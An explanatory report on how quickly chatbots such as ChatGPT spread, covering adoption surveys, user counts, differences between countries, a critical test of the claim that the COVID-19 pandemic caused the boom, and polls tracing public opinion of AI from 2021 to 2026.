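Lack of awareness explains only part of the age gap in chatbot use. Among people who have heard of chatbots, about 69% of those under 30 use them, compared with about 33% of those aged 65 and over. Older people also have fewer occasions to try one, since most have left work and school.

People in their 30s and 40s have nearly caught up with younger adults in chatbot use. Pew describes the rise in their use since 2024 as steep. Work is one plausible reason, because about four in ten employed people under 50 use chatbots for their jobs. Although young adults use chatbots heavily, they expect worse from AI than older people do.

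Similar shares of men and women now use chatbots at all (50% and 47%), whereas two years earlier men were 11 points ahead. Men still use them more often, with 27% doing so daily compared with 20% of women.

### Faster than the computer and the internet

Many people say that chatbots spread faster than any earlier technology. The most careful comparison is in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The three economists added questions about generative AI to an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 and collected more than 10,000 responses in August and November 2024. They copied the wording that the US government's Current Population Survey used in 1984 to ask workers whether they used a computer for their job. The survey first defined generative AI and gave examples. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of it and skipped the remaining questions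 about it.

Researchers found that 39.6% of working-age adults used generative AI. They compared its spread with that of computers and the internet by counting the years since each technology's first mass-market product, which they took to be ChatGPT in 2022, the IBM personal computer in 1981 and the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995. The internet had reached about 20% of Americans after two years, and computers had reached about 20% after three. By this measure, generative AI spread about twice as fast as the internet.

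Generative AI's early lead over the personal computer came from use outside work. About 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, and 25% used computers for theirs in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's launch. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%. Few people in 1984 had reason to buy an expensive computer for their home, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. By 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access.

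The comparison therefore mostly measures how cheap it was to start. Bick and colleagues likewise note that similar rates of use at work don't imply that chatbots are as useful as computers were. Chatbots spread quickly partly because many people already had internet access and smartphones, which had been slower and more expensive to adopt.

The result also depends on the starting dates, which the economists chose partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting from 1977, when three popular home computers went on sale, makes computers look even slower. Counting generative AI from 2020, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to developers, would shrink its lead a lot. It would then have taken four years to reach 40%, and the internet had reached roughly 36% after four years, if one draws a straight line between its figures for the second and seventh years. GPT-3 was hardly a mass-market product, so 2022 is the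 better choice, but "twice as fast" is a rough estimate.

An online survey may also attract people who like technology. Bick and colleagues got a similar result, 40.7%, when they put the same questions to a second online sample, but that sample could have the same bias. Their comparison with Pew, which also surveys people without internet access, is more useful. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of people aged 18 to 64 had used ChatGPT, and Bick and colleagues found 29% in late summer and autumn. Use had some months to grow between the two surveys, so there is no sign that the online sample overstated use.

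Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, estimate that the share of working-age adults who use generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The share rose every quarter, by about two and a half points on average, and growth has not yet slowed. The 2024 figure is about five points higher than the one in their earlier paper, which covers some of the same months, so the two should not go on one chart.

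Age explains most of the difference between that 61.8% and Pew's 49%. Without people over 64, Pew's figure rises to about 56%, based on rough population shares for each age group. The economists' figure for the same quarter was 57.9%, which includes people who use only picture generators. The two surveys used different methods but gave similar results, with somewhat more than half of working-age Americans using these tools in early 2026.

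Estimates of use at work vary much more. Crane, Green and Soto compared 16 surveys and found rates from about 5% to about 40% for mid-2024, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Part of the spread may come from whether the surveys asked workers or firms. Employees can start using a chatbot without telling anyone, and in early 2024 only 5.4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used generative AI. Adoption figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether they count firms or people, and over what period.

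### ChatGPT's users worldwide

An outside estimate found that 100 million people visited ChatGPT at least once in January 2023. OpenAI later began publishing weekly figures, a stricter measure because a given week's count usually misses someone who visits once a month. The first weekly figure of 100 million, in November 2023, therefore doesn't mean that use had been flat since January.

| Date | Weekly users |
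|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | more than 300 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Most of the earlier figures appear in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026), a report from the South Korean news site iNews24. It attributes a slowdown in ChatGPT's growth at the end of 2025 to competition from Google and Anthropic, and reports that OpenAI missed an internal target of a billion users by the end of the year. ChatGPT added about 50 million weekly users a month for most of 2025, but only about 25 million a month between October and February. Some of the missing growth may have gone to other chatbots, so chatbot use overall may not have slowed.

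On 31 July 2026 OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) notes that this figure covered all of the company's products, including its programming tool Codex. OpenAI also didn't say whether it was counting weekly or monthly users, so the figure doesn't belong in the table.

Growth then picked up sharply. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said that ChatGPT itself had 1.2 billion weekly users. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) puts the gain at 200 million in two months, about twice the monthly rate of 2025. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that a month later the company repeated the 1.2 billion figure and said that more than 100 million of these users, about one in twelve, paid. In February OpenAI had counted just over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million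 paying business users.

All of these numbers come from OpenAI, which has a motive to show growth because it has been preparing to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app had a billion users a month, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). This outside estimate roughly supports OpenAI's figure of 900 million a week in February, since a monthly count should exceed a weekly one and the app estimate leaves out people who use only the website. Neither figure is an exact count of people, because some accounts are shared and some people have two. If 1.2 billion is about right, roughly one person in seven uses ChatGPT in a given week.

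### Differences between countries

Comparisons between countries are less reliable than trends within one country. Google and Ipsos, which had run the eight-country survey of 2019, surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries in autumn 2024, and 48% said they had used generative AI in the past year. Bick and colleagues found a lower share, 39.6%, in the United States at about the same time. The difference fits the greater enthusiasm for AI in countries such as India and Nigeria in 2019, but it may also reflect how the survey was done. In poorer countries online panels lean towards educated people in cities, and a question about the past year also counts people who tried a chatbot only once.

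Microsoft instead estimates use from the activity it can observe on its own platforms. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft takes anonymous records of who visited a generative AI website or app in the second half of 2025 and scales them up to each country's population aged 15 to 64. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind in a month, and uses a regional average for countries with too little data of their own.

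Microsoft estimates that about 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with about 28% in the United States. The American figure is half what Bick and colleagues found in the same months. People may overstate their use in surveys, but Microsoft probably also misses a good deal of use because it has to infer what people do on phones it doesn't observe. Its ranking of countries is somewhat more reliable than the percentages, but could also be wrong where people mainly go online by phone.

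OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so in early 2023 most people there could read about it but had no easy way to try it. Some reached it through resellers or software that disguised their location. The search company Baidu presented its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after new government rules on generative AI took effect. Chinese users got a mainstream chatbot about nine months after Americans did.

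Chinese users caught up quickly once domestic products were good and free. The China Internet Network Information Center, the state body that surveys internet use, counted 249 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024 and 515 million in June 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and other Chinese companies soon built it into apps people already had. Given the timing, DeepSeek probably caused much of the growth, though ByteDance's chatbot Doubao was also spreading fast.

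International measures largely miss these people. Microsoft's data cover parts of China poorly, and OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion can include few people who live there. The number of people worldwide who use a chatbot every week must therefore be well above ChatGPT's total. Nobody has published a reliable count, because many people outside China use several chatbots and adding up the companies' figures would count them more than once.

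## Whether the pandemic explains the rise of chatbots

More than a billion people took up chatbots within four years of a pandemic that had moved much of work, school and social life online, so it is natural to suspect that the pandemic was responsible. Babu George, who teaches business at Alcorn State University, makes the fullest argument for this in *From Remote Work to AI Revolution* (2026). He thinks COVID-19 compressed perhaps a decade of progress in generative AI into two or three years.

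### George's argument

George combines three theories about how technology changes. Companies usually delay adopting new tools because of the risk, but lockdowns made the old way of working impossible, so doing nothing became riskier. Whole populations also went online at once, and George argues that their activity produced huge amounts of data, which improved AI systems. Better systems then attracted more users, who produced more data. Finally, the institutions that normally slow new technology down were weaker than usual. Regulators gave emergency approvals, organisations skipped their normal purchasing procedures, and patients accepted video appointments with doctors.

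George estimates that without the pandemic, major AI releases would have come two or three years later, and some of today's abilities might not have arrived until the late 2020s.

Part of this is clearly right, since Americans did about half their paid work hours from home between April and December 2020, up from 5% before the pandemic. But George's paper is a conceptual analysis that fits studies he thought relevant into a framework. He did not compare places or periods that the pandemic affected to different degrees, and he gives no calculation for the figure of two or three years.

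His argument also mixes claims that need different evidence. The pandemic could have made chatbots possible by giving developers data, money or freedom they would otherwise have lacked. It could have sped up adoption by making people readier to use chatbots. Or it could have shaped how people received them by affecting what else was in the news and on investors' minds when ChatGPT came out. These effects are separate, so lockdowns might have got many office workers used to working through a screen without contributing anything to the technology.

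### Data, money and rules

GPT-3 learned almost nothing from pandemic-era text, although George writes that its release in June 2020 coincided with the worldwide move online and that the model benefited from it. OpenAI had already published its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in May 2020, and most of the training text was older. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the training mix, and OpenAI used only its monthly collections from 2016 to 2019. Another 22% came from WebText2, a set of web pages that OpenAI's researchers had already described in January 2020. The rest came from books and Wikipedia, and the paper gives no dates for either. A few Wikipedia articles could have been from early 2020, but Wikipedia made up only 3% of the mix.

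OpenAI wasn't short of text, either. Its researchers cut the Common Crawl collections from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by filtering for quality and removing duplicates. Training GPT-3 used less than half of what remained, so more text from 2020 would hardly have helped.

George ties GPT-3's leap in ability directly to the volume and variety of data available during the pandemic. The GPT-3 paper contains a better test of that idea. OpenAI trained eight models of the same design, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network), each on 300 billion pieces of words from the same mix. The larger models generally did better, and since the amount of training text was the same, the improvement came from size. Dario Amodei, who then led research at OpenAI, likewise said in a press statement about the paper that the team had set out to build a model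 ten times larger than any before it, and that the new ability emerged from that.

George's claim could be true of ChatGPT even though it is wrong about GPT-3. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 models on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, ChatGPT's base model finished training in early 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 September 2021 for a later model in the family. ChatGPT could have learned from about a year and a half of pandemic-era text, but OpenAI has not published the mix of its training data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of that text it included.

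A surge in data during the pandemic would help explain the rise of chatbots only if it included text that people would not otherwise have written, and only if developers had been running out of text. George's main evidence of a surge is that American online shopping grew by 32.4% in 2020, but language models don't learn to write from purchase data. Code is a likelier route, because GPT-3.5 learned from a lot of it and George says that contributions to open-source software surged, though he gives no figures for that.

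Model size, a crude measure of progress, grew more slowly after May 2020 than before. If the pandemic had compressed a decade of progress, the pace should have picked up. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion a year later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of the next two years, had 540 billion in April 2022. Size grew more than a hundredfold in the fifteen months to May 2020 and about threefold in the two years after. Progress did not slow as much as these figures suggest, because developers also improved models in other ways in those years, including with human feedback.

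George's funding figures support his case better. Venture capital investment in generative AI rose from $408 million in 2018 to $4.8 billion in 2021, and funding for all AI start-ups rose from about $26 billion in 2020 to more than $65 billion in 2021. The first comparison starts two years before the pandemic, so it can't show how much of the growth came after COVID-19 arrived. The second covers a year in which venture investment in start-ups of every kind roughly doubled, helped by very low interest rates. Central banks had cut those rates because of the pandemic, so the pandemic did help AI companies raise money, but it also helped other start-ups, such as food-delivery apps.

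Little of this money explains ChatGPT in particular. OpenAI's main backer was Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Microsoft invested about $2 billion more during the pandemic, according to later press accounts, and nobody can say whether it would have done so in a normal year. Its much larger investment of $10 billion came in January 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded, and was twice what venture investors had put into generative AI in all of 2021.

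Weakened institutions may help explain the growth of telemedicine, but they are a poor explanation for the rise of chatbots. OpenAI needed no regulator's permission to put a chatbot on the web in the United States in 2022, and would have needed none in 2019. Institutions that did have power over chatbots used it after the pandemic. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023, Italy's privacy regulator forced it offline in that country for about a month that spring, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the Chinese public only after new rules took effect. Companies also kept their usual caution. Most were evidently still waiting in early 2024, when only 5.4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI of any kind to produce goods or services.

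George also argues that remote collaboration sped up AI research. One of his examples of progress during the crisis is AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicted protein shapes very accurately in a 2020 contest. But DeepMind had entered an earlier version in the same contest in 2018, so the project was well under way before the pandemic. George does not consider that the pandemic may also have slowed AI down. A worldwide chip shortage from late 2020 made the processors AI developers need scarce and expensive.

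### Remote work, digital habits and loneliness

The best evidence for a pandemic effect concerns how quickly firms adopted generative AI once it was available. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, asked whether companies that hired more remote workers during the pandemic adopted it sooner. He proposes that adopting one technology makes the next one cheaper to adopt. A company that went remote had to move its files online, tighten its security and hire technical staff, all of which also help when it wants to use a chatbot.

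A company that likes new technology might adopt both remote work and AI without one causing the other. Schubert therefore needed differences in remote work that were unrelated to a firm's taste for technology, and he found them in local competition for workers. If a firm's jobs can be done from home and its local rivals can offer remote work, the firm has to offer it too or lose staff. For each firm, he multiplied the share of jobs in its local markets that could be done remotely by the share of its own jobs that could be, both measured in 2019. He used the product to predict the firm's remote hiring in 2021 and 2022, controlling for each share separately, for industry, and for the firm's earlier demand for technology skills.

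He searched nearly all online job advertisements in the United States for mentions of generative AI in the year to September 2024. A rise of 10 percentage points in a firm's remote hiring raised the share of its advertisements that mentioned generative AI by 0.4 points. When he compared different occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points.

The average firm in the sample posted 194 advertisements, of which about 0.1% mentioned generative AI. For such a firm, an extra 0.4 percentage points is less than one advertisement, but it is several times the average share. The average describes few firms well, because most never mentioned generative AI while some mentioned it in more than a tenth of their advertisements.

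Schubert ran a placebo test to check whether his method was just detecting companies inclined to adopt technology, which should already have been changing faster before the pandemic. Across firms, predicted remote work in 2021 and 2022 had no relation to changes in demand for AI skills, advanced degrees or remote staff between 2017 and 2019. The same test within firms had too little data to be informative. Leaving out technology companies halved the effect across firms but barely changed it within them.

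The direction of the effect looks more certain than its size. The 2025 version of Schubert's *Organizational Technology Ladders* estimated the effect at 0.6 points across firms and 2.2 points within them. The within-firm estimate has since fallen by two-thirds, after he counted hybrid jobs as remote and changed how he built his prediction for individual occupations.

The earlier version also found that after ChatGPT came out, the firms whose work generative AI could most easily automate cut the remote share of their hiring by about 19% compared with similar firms. Remote work may therefore have helped firms adopt AI, which may then have helped reduce remote work. Both versions measured formal hiring in 2023 and 2024, so they can't explain why tens of millions of people had already tried ChatGPT by January 2023, mostly without asking an employer.

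Surveys of individual workers show a similar connection between working from home and AI, but they don't establish its cause. *Use AI?* (Steiner, 2025), an article for the consulting firm Korn Ferry, reports figures from WFH Research, a group of economists who have surveyed Americans about working from home since May 2020.

| Where people work | Used generative AI for work, December 2024 | Used generative AI for work, 2025 |
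|---|---|---|
| Always on site | 13% | 16% |
| Partly at home | 35% | 39% |
| Always at home | 31% | 32% |

Hybrid workers, who split their week between home and the office, use chatbots the most. If working from home itself led people to chatbots, fully remote workers should use them the most. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that the pattern still held in August 2026 and that earnings followed the same order, with hybrid workers earning the most and on-site workers the least. Hybrid jobs tend to be well-paid desk jobs with a lot of writing and analysis, and chatbots are most useful in those jobs. Nurses and bricklayers have to work in person and also have less use for ChatGPT. These differences between jobs could explain most of the gap in chatbot use, although the survey can't show how much.

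The timing doesn't fit a simple link either. Americans with a bachelor's degree worked 54.5% of their days at home in 2020, 37.2% in 2022 and 30.8% in the first part of 2026. Remote work fell throughout the years when chatbot use was rising. A delayed effect is possible, but only if people kept the skills they learned in 2020 even as they worked from home less.

Wider digital habits are harder to test. It seems plausible that two years of video calls and online forms left some people, particularly older ones, more comfortable with typing requests into a web page. But about nine in ten American adults already used the internet in 2019, and a chatbot demands little more skill than a search engine. If the pandemic had created a large unmet demand for conversation with machines, GPT-3 should have benefited, since developers were building chatbots on it from the summer of 2020. It had a million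 users after two years, according to Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, and ChatGPT had a million in five days. (OpenAI's waiting list held GPT-3 back until November 2021, so the comparison is less stark than it looks.)

Loneliness drove some people to chatbots during lockdown, as Replika's record month in April 2020 showed, but it probably doesn't explain the rise of ChatGPT, because companionship is a small part of what people use ChatGPT for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025, by which time about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%, according to United Nations University's summary of the study. Computer programming made up 4.2%, more than both together.

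Other evidence makes companionship look more common. Gizmodo points out that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that about one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships, and that another study found about half of adult users had turned to one for psychological support. These findings can all be true, because the 1.9% figure is a share of messages and the others are shares of people. Someone who regularly asks ChatGPT for recipes and help with emails, and once sends two messages about a divorce, has used it for support but adds very little to the share of messages. People were also sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is nearly 50 million.

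The message data cover ChatGPT but not apps sold specifically as companions, and they contain little evidence about why people first signed up in the winter of 2022. But if loneliness had been the main reason, most of those people would have had to find other uses very quickly.

### News, cryptocurrency and layoffs

The pandemic's aftermath could have helped chatbots even if the pandemic itself did not. When ChatGPT was released in late 2022, COVID-19 was taking up much less of the news, enthusiasm for cryptocurrency had collapsed, and technology companies were cutting jobs, so there may have been more room for a new technology to attract attention.

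The German monitoring project at CAIS found slightly fewer AI articles in 2022 than in 2021, although AI coverage should have grown as COVID-19 receded, even before ChatGPT, if the pandemic had been crowding it out. Other subjects, above all Russia's invasion of Ukraine and inflation, filled the space that COVID-19 left in the news that year. After ChatGPT's release, the surge in coverage came about two months after the surge in users.

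The news agenda probably did matter in a weaker sense. German newspapers cut their AI coverage sharply in spring 2020, and if OpenAI had launched ChatGPT that April, it would have competed with daily death counts for reporters' time. But with schools shut and parents desperate, a chatbot that could help with homework might well have spread faster then, even with less press.

Cryptocurrency's decline is a weaker explanation for the rise in AI coverage than it first appears. Bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value in 2022, and the metaverse, the idea of social life in shared virtual worlds, also did badly. Facebook, which had renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to reflect its focus on the metaverse, lost nearly two-thirds of its market value in 2022. But if reporters had moved from cryptocurrency to AI, cryptocurrency coverage should have fallen as AI coverage rose. Instead, the collapse of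 the exchange FTX pushed cryptocurrency coverage well above coverage of ChatGPT, at least until spring 2023.

Journalists had reasons to cover chatbots that did not depend on the pandemic. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the institute Data & Society, told Columbia Journalism Review that the volume of coverage might partly reflect chatbots' direct implications for journalism. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, blamed shrinking newsrooms and the need for search traffic, which push editors to cover every angle of a popular subject. Still, in the first months of public use, COVID-19 vaccination was the largest single topic in the ChatGPT screenshots that people shared on Twitter, though it accounted for under 1% of them.

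The technology downturn has a clearer link to the pandemic. Online companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, when people were at home and borrowing was cheap. Inflation then led the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4% by December. Investors became less patient with unprofitable companies, and demand for online services returned to roughly normal. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts three weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company announced about 40,000 more in January 2023. Schubert's 2025 paper describes the early-2023 layoffs as probably unrelated to ChatGPT, which seems right, since companies had planned most of them before they could have known what effect it would have.

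The downturn may have pushed money toward AI. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts and its new investment in OpenAI within a week of each other. Executives and investors who had lost faith in older investments had a reason to look for new ones. Some investors were already backing AI before ChatGPT. In October 2022, six weeks before its release, Stability AI raised $101 million and Jasper, whose software writes marketing copy, raised $125 million, in a year when most start-ups were struggling for funds.

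Those deals can support either view, because both companies already had products that worked, and investors looking for something new to fund had passed over many other fields. The downturn could explain why money moved into AI so abruptly in 2023 and why newspapers covered AI so heavily in their business pages, but not why a schoolteacher tried ChatGPT in December 2022. It probably affected how companies and the press received chatbots more than how quickly the public started using them.

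### Technical readiness

The main rival explanation is that chatbots took off in late 2022 because a good enough model became available through a free, simple chat page, which would have happened without a pandemic. The sequence of steps supports this, since each built on the one before and none needed people to be at home. OpenAI's researchers had found by January 2020 that language models improve predictably as they grow, so the company had good reason to build GPT-3 before COVID-19 had spread far. Training on human preferences then made the model follow instructions, and a chat page let anyone use it.

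Differences in what chatbots could do and how their makers presented them also explain the failures better than the pandemic does. Replika had lonely users and a pandemic, and Messenger bots had an audience of hundreds of millions, but neither became the public's idea of AI. BlenderBot 3 and Galactica came out in the same year as ChatGPT, with the same news agenda and bored investors, and had little lasting effect. If the timing had been right for any chatbot, one of these should have done better.

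Readiness is a circular explanation, though, if the only evidence that a product was ready is that it succeeded. Months before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI had published results showing that people preferred InstructGPT's answers, which is some independent evidence of readiness. But readiness only narrows the launch to a range of dates. The same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, and OpenAI shelved its chatbot before reversing that decision in mid-November. A different decision could have moved the launch to spring 2022 or to 2023, or let another company go first.

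People's readiness to use chatbots does not fully explain the speed of adoption either. Chatbots spread faster than the personal computer and the internet largely because people already had the devices and connections they needed. Most had them before 2020, but the pandemic may have led some people to buy laptops and made some more confident with technology. That would have contributed modestly to adoption, even if the pandemic did nothing for the technology itself.

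### Comparisons that could tell the claims apart

Everyone lived through the pandemic, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. But its severity and the response to it varied a great deal, and these differences could be used for some tests.

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic made chatbots possible | Models' abilities by release date, from 2018 to 2022 | Progress speeds up after early 2020, beyond the earlier trend |
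| It sped up adoption | Countries with similar jobs and incomes but different lockdowns | Earlier and heavier use where lockdowns were longer |
| It sped up adoption | People who had similar jobs in 2019, some of whom went remote | Earlier use among those who went remote |
| It shaped reception | Individual news outlets, month by month, from 2021 to 2023 | The outlets whose COVID-19 coverage fell most add the most AI stories |

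Most of the data needed to compare countries already exist. Researchers at Oxford scored governments' restrictions for every day of the pandemic. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) draws on a 2024 European survey that asked workers in many countries whether they use AI at work, with ChatGPT among the examples. The survey recorded only yes or no answers and left out private use, but its wording was the same in every country, which is rare. ChatGPT also launched in nearly all these countries on the same day, so different release dates can't explain differences in take-up among them.

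Comparing Sweden with Denmark and Norway would be a useful test. Sweden kept restaurants and primary schools open in spring 2020 while the other two closed them, and the three countries are similar in wealth, internet access and command of English. If lockdowns trained people to use chatbots, Swedes should have adopted them more slowly than Danes and Norwegians. Three countries are too few to prove much, and a comparison across all of Europe would have to account for differences in the number of office jobs. Countries with many office jobs locked down more easily and also have more use for chatbots. No published study seems to have made the comparison.

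Rough evidence from other countries doesn't suggest that lockdowns had a large effect. China had some of the longest and strictest restrictions in the world and abandoned them only in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's launch. Yet because Chinese users couldn't easily get ChatGPT, use of generative AI surged there only once good domestic chatbots were free. The availability of a good product evidently mattered much more than the experience of lockdown. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT was growing faster in lower-income countries, where relatively few people had been able to work from home, than in rich ones. That growth started from a low base, so it is weak evidence by itself.

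Comparing individuals would be more convincing than comparing countries. A few long-running household surveys, such as the UK's Understanding Society, questioned the same people before and during the pandemic, and recorded who worked from home and who felt lonely in 2020. If the organisers also ask when each person first used a chatbot, researchers could check whether people who worked from home in 2020 started earlier than people of the same age and occupation who did not. They could test loneliness in the same way. People's memories of when they started would be imprecise, and become less reliable each year.

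## How opinions and political priorities changed

By 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots and almost all had heard of AI. Over the same period, opinion of AI became less favorable in the United States and among respondents to a careful Swiss survey, even though people often stop fearing a technology once it becomes ordinary. The polls provide much stronger evidence that opinion changed than of why it did.

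### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, then asked 1,488 others the same questions in July and August 2023. A polling company set quotas for age, sex and language region and weighted both samples to match the adult population.

Participants first read a short definition of AI, with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, and were told to ignore the superhuman machines in films like *Terminator*. They then considered seven decisions an AI system might make: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a medical treatment, and releasing a prisoner. For each decision, they said how acceptable it would be for AI to make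 it and how people and AI should share the work. The table shows the answers averaged over all seven decisions.

| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decision not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
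| A human should decide, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI can decide, but a human should check | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI can decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount in four of the seven cases. (The paper gives the number as five in one sentence, but its main chart shows four.) The desired level of human control rose in five. Opposition mostly became more intense. The share who found AI decisions unacceptable to any degree rose from 47% to 52%, while the share who chose the strongest answer rose by six points.

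Baumann and colleagues describe the second result as more demand for human oversight, which is slightly misleading. From 2022 to 2023, the share of people who wanted AI to decide under human supervision fell, while the share who wanted AI kept out of the decision rose. Two-thirds still preferred some mix of human and AI decision-making.

The drop in acceptance came mostly from women and people with less education. People with university degrees hardly changed their views. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, while men's fell significantly only for loans.

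The two surveys can't show whether ChatGPT, which came out between them, caused the drop in acceptance. Acceptance may already have been falling, as American support for autonomous surgery and weapons did between 2018 and 2020. Other events in the 17 months between the surveys may also have affected opinion. Switzerland lifted most of its COVID-19 restrictions five days after the first survey ended, and Russia invaded Ukraine a week later. In March 2023 the bank Credit Suisse collapsed, which might have made people warier of how banks decide on loans.

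Researchers usually isolate an event's effect by comparing people who experienced it with people who did not, but ChatGPT reached the whole country at once. By summer 2023, 96% of the Swiss sample had heard of it and 45% had tried it. Baumann and colleagues couldn't check whether those who tried it had changed their minds, because the 2022 survey had different respondents. The survey's definition of AI also included no chatbots among its examples, and its questions covered decisions few people would use ChatGPT for, such as whether to release a prisoner. If ChatGPT did cause the drop, it did so by changing how people felt about AI in general. That is plausible, but Baumann and colleagues write only that the boom "is associated with" lower acceptance.

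### American concern since 2021

Pew's surveys on whether Americans are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life are better evidence of when opinion changed, because two of them came before the main shift.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
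| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Concern about AI barely changed in the year before ChatGPT's launch or in the two weeks after it. It then rose by 14 points in less than eight months and stayed there. A slow trend that began before chatbots is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, at least in the United States. Whatever changed people's minds probably happened in the first seven months of 2023.

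In those months chatbots spread and news coverage of AI multiplied. In March thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful systems, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Pew's figures can't separate these causes, but only 14% of adults had tried ChatGPT by March, so many of the newly concerned were probably reacting to what they had heard. In the Dutch panel, the tone of people's news sources had no detectable effect on their opinion of ChatGPT, but that study compared people who saw different coverage, so it could easily miss an effect that reached everyone.

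Between 2023 and 2025, concern about AI stayed level while the share of adults who used ChatGPT more than doubled. If familiarity made people much more comfortable with AI, concern should have fallen. Perhaps it fell among some users while other people grew more worried, but surveys that sample different people each time can't show that.

According to the article *What does the American public really think of AI?*, Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University in New York surveyed nearly 500 Americans in March 2021 and nearly 500 others in April 2023. They asked about artificial general intelligence, here a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. The 2023 group believed more strongly that someone could build such a system and was more firmly against giving it the same rights as a human. Both groups were, on average, weakly in favour of building it, with no significant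 change between the surveys.

So people had come to take the idea more seriously without turning against it. The comparison has a serious problem, though, because Google closed the survey service that Jones and Skiena had used in 2021, and they switched to Prolific, whose participants sign up to take paid studies online. These participants may well have followed the news about ChatGPT more closely than the average American, which could explain why they took the idea more seriously even if nobody had changed their mind. The samples were also small enough that, for a result near 50%, a difference of about six points between them could be chance, so the surveys could have missed a modest change in support for building such a system.

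### Opinion in 2026

In February 2026, 40% of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one, according to Gottfried and colleagues. More also expected it to harm than help them personally. In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

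Other polls also found that most people thought AI was developing too fast. In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In an early May poll from YouGov (2026), 71% said it was too fast. About three weeks later, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents held this view. The polls worded the question differently, so the small differences between their results aren't evidence of a trend.

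Opinion seems to have worsened again in 2026 after the two flat years. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans reported using AI more than they had a year earlier, but they thought it did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. Trust in the information AI generates stayed low. The share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

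The drop was steeper in polls by Navigator Research, a project run by Democratic pollsters. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that 49% of Americans had a favourable view of AI in December 2025 and 41% an unfavourable one. By September 2026, 42% had a favourable view and 51% an unfavourable one. In the September poll, 55% said they used AI tools at least once a week, so quite a few people must use AI regularly without liking it.

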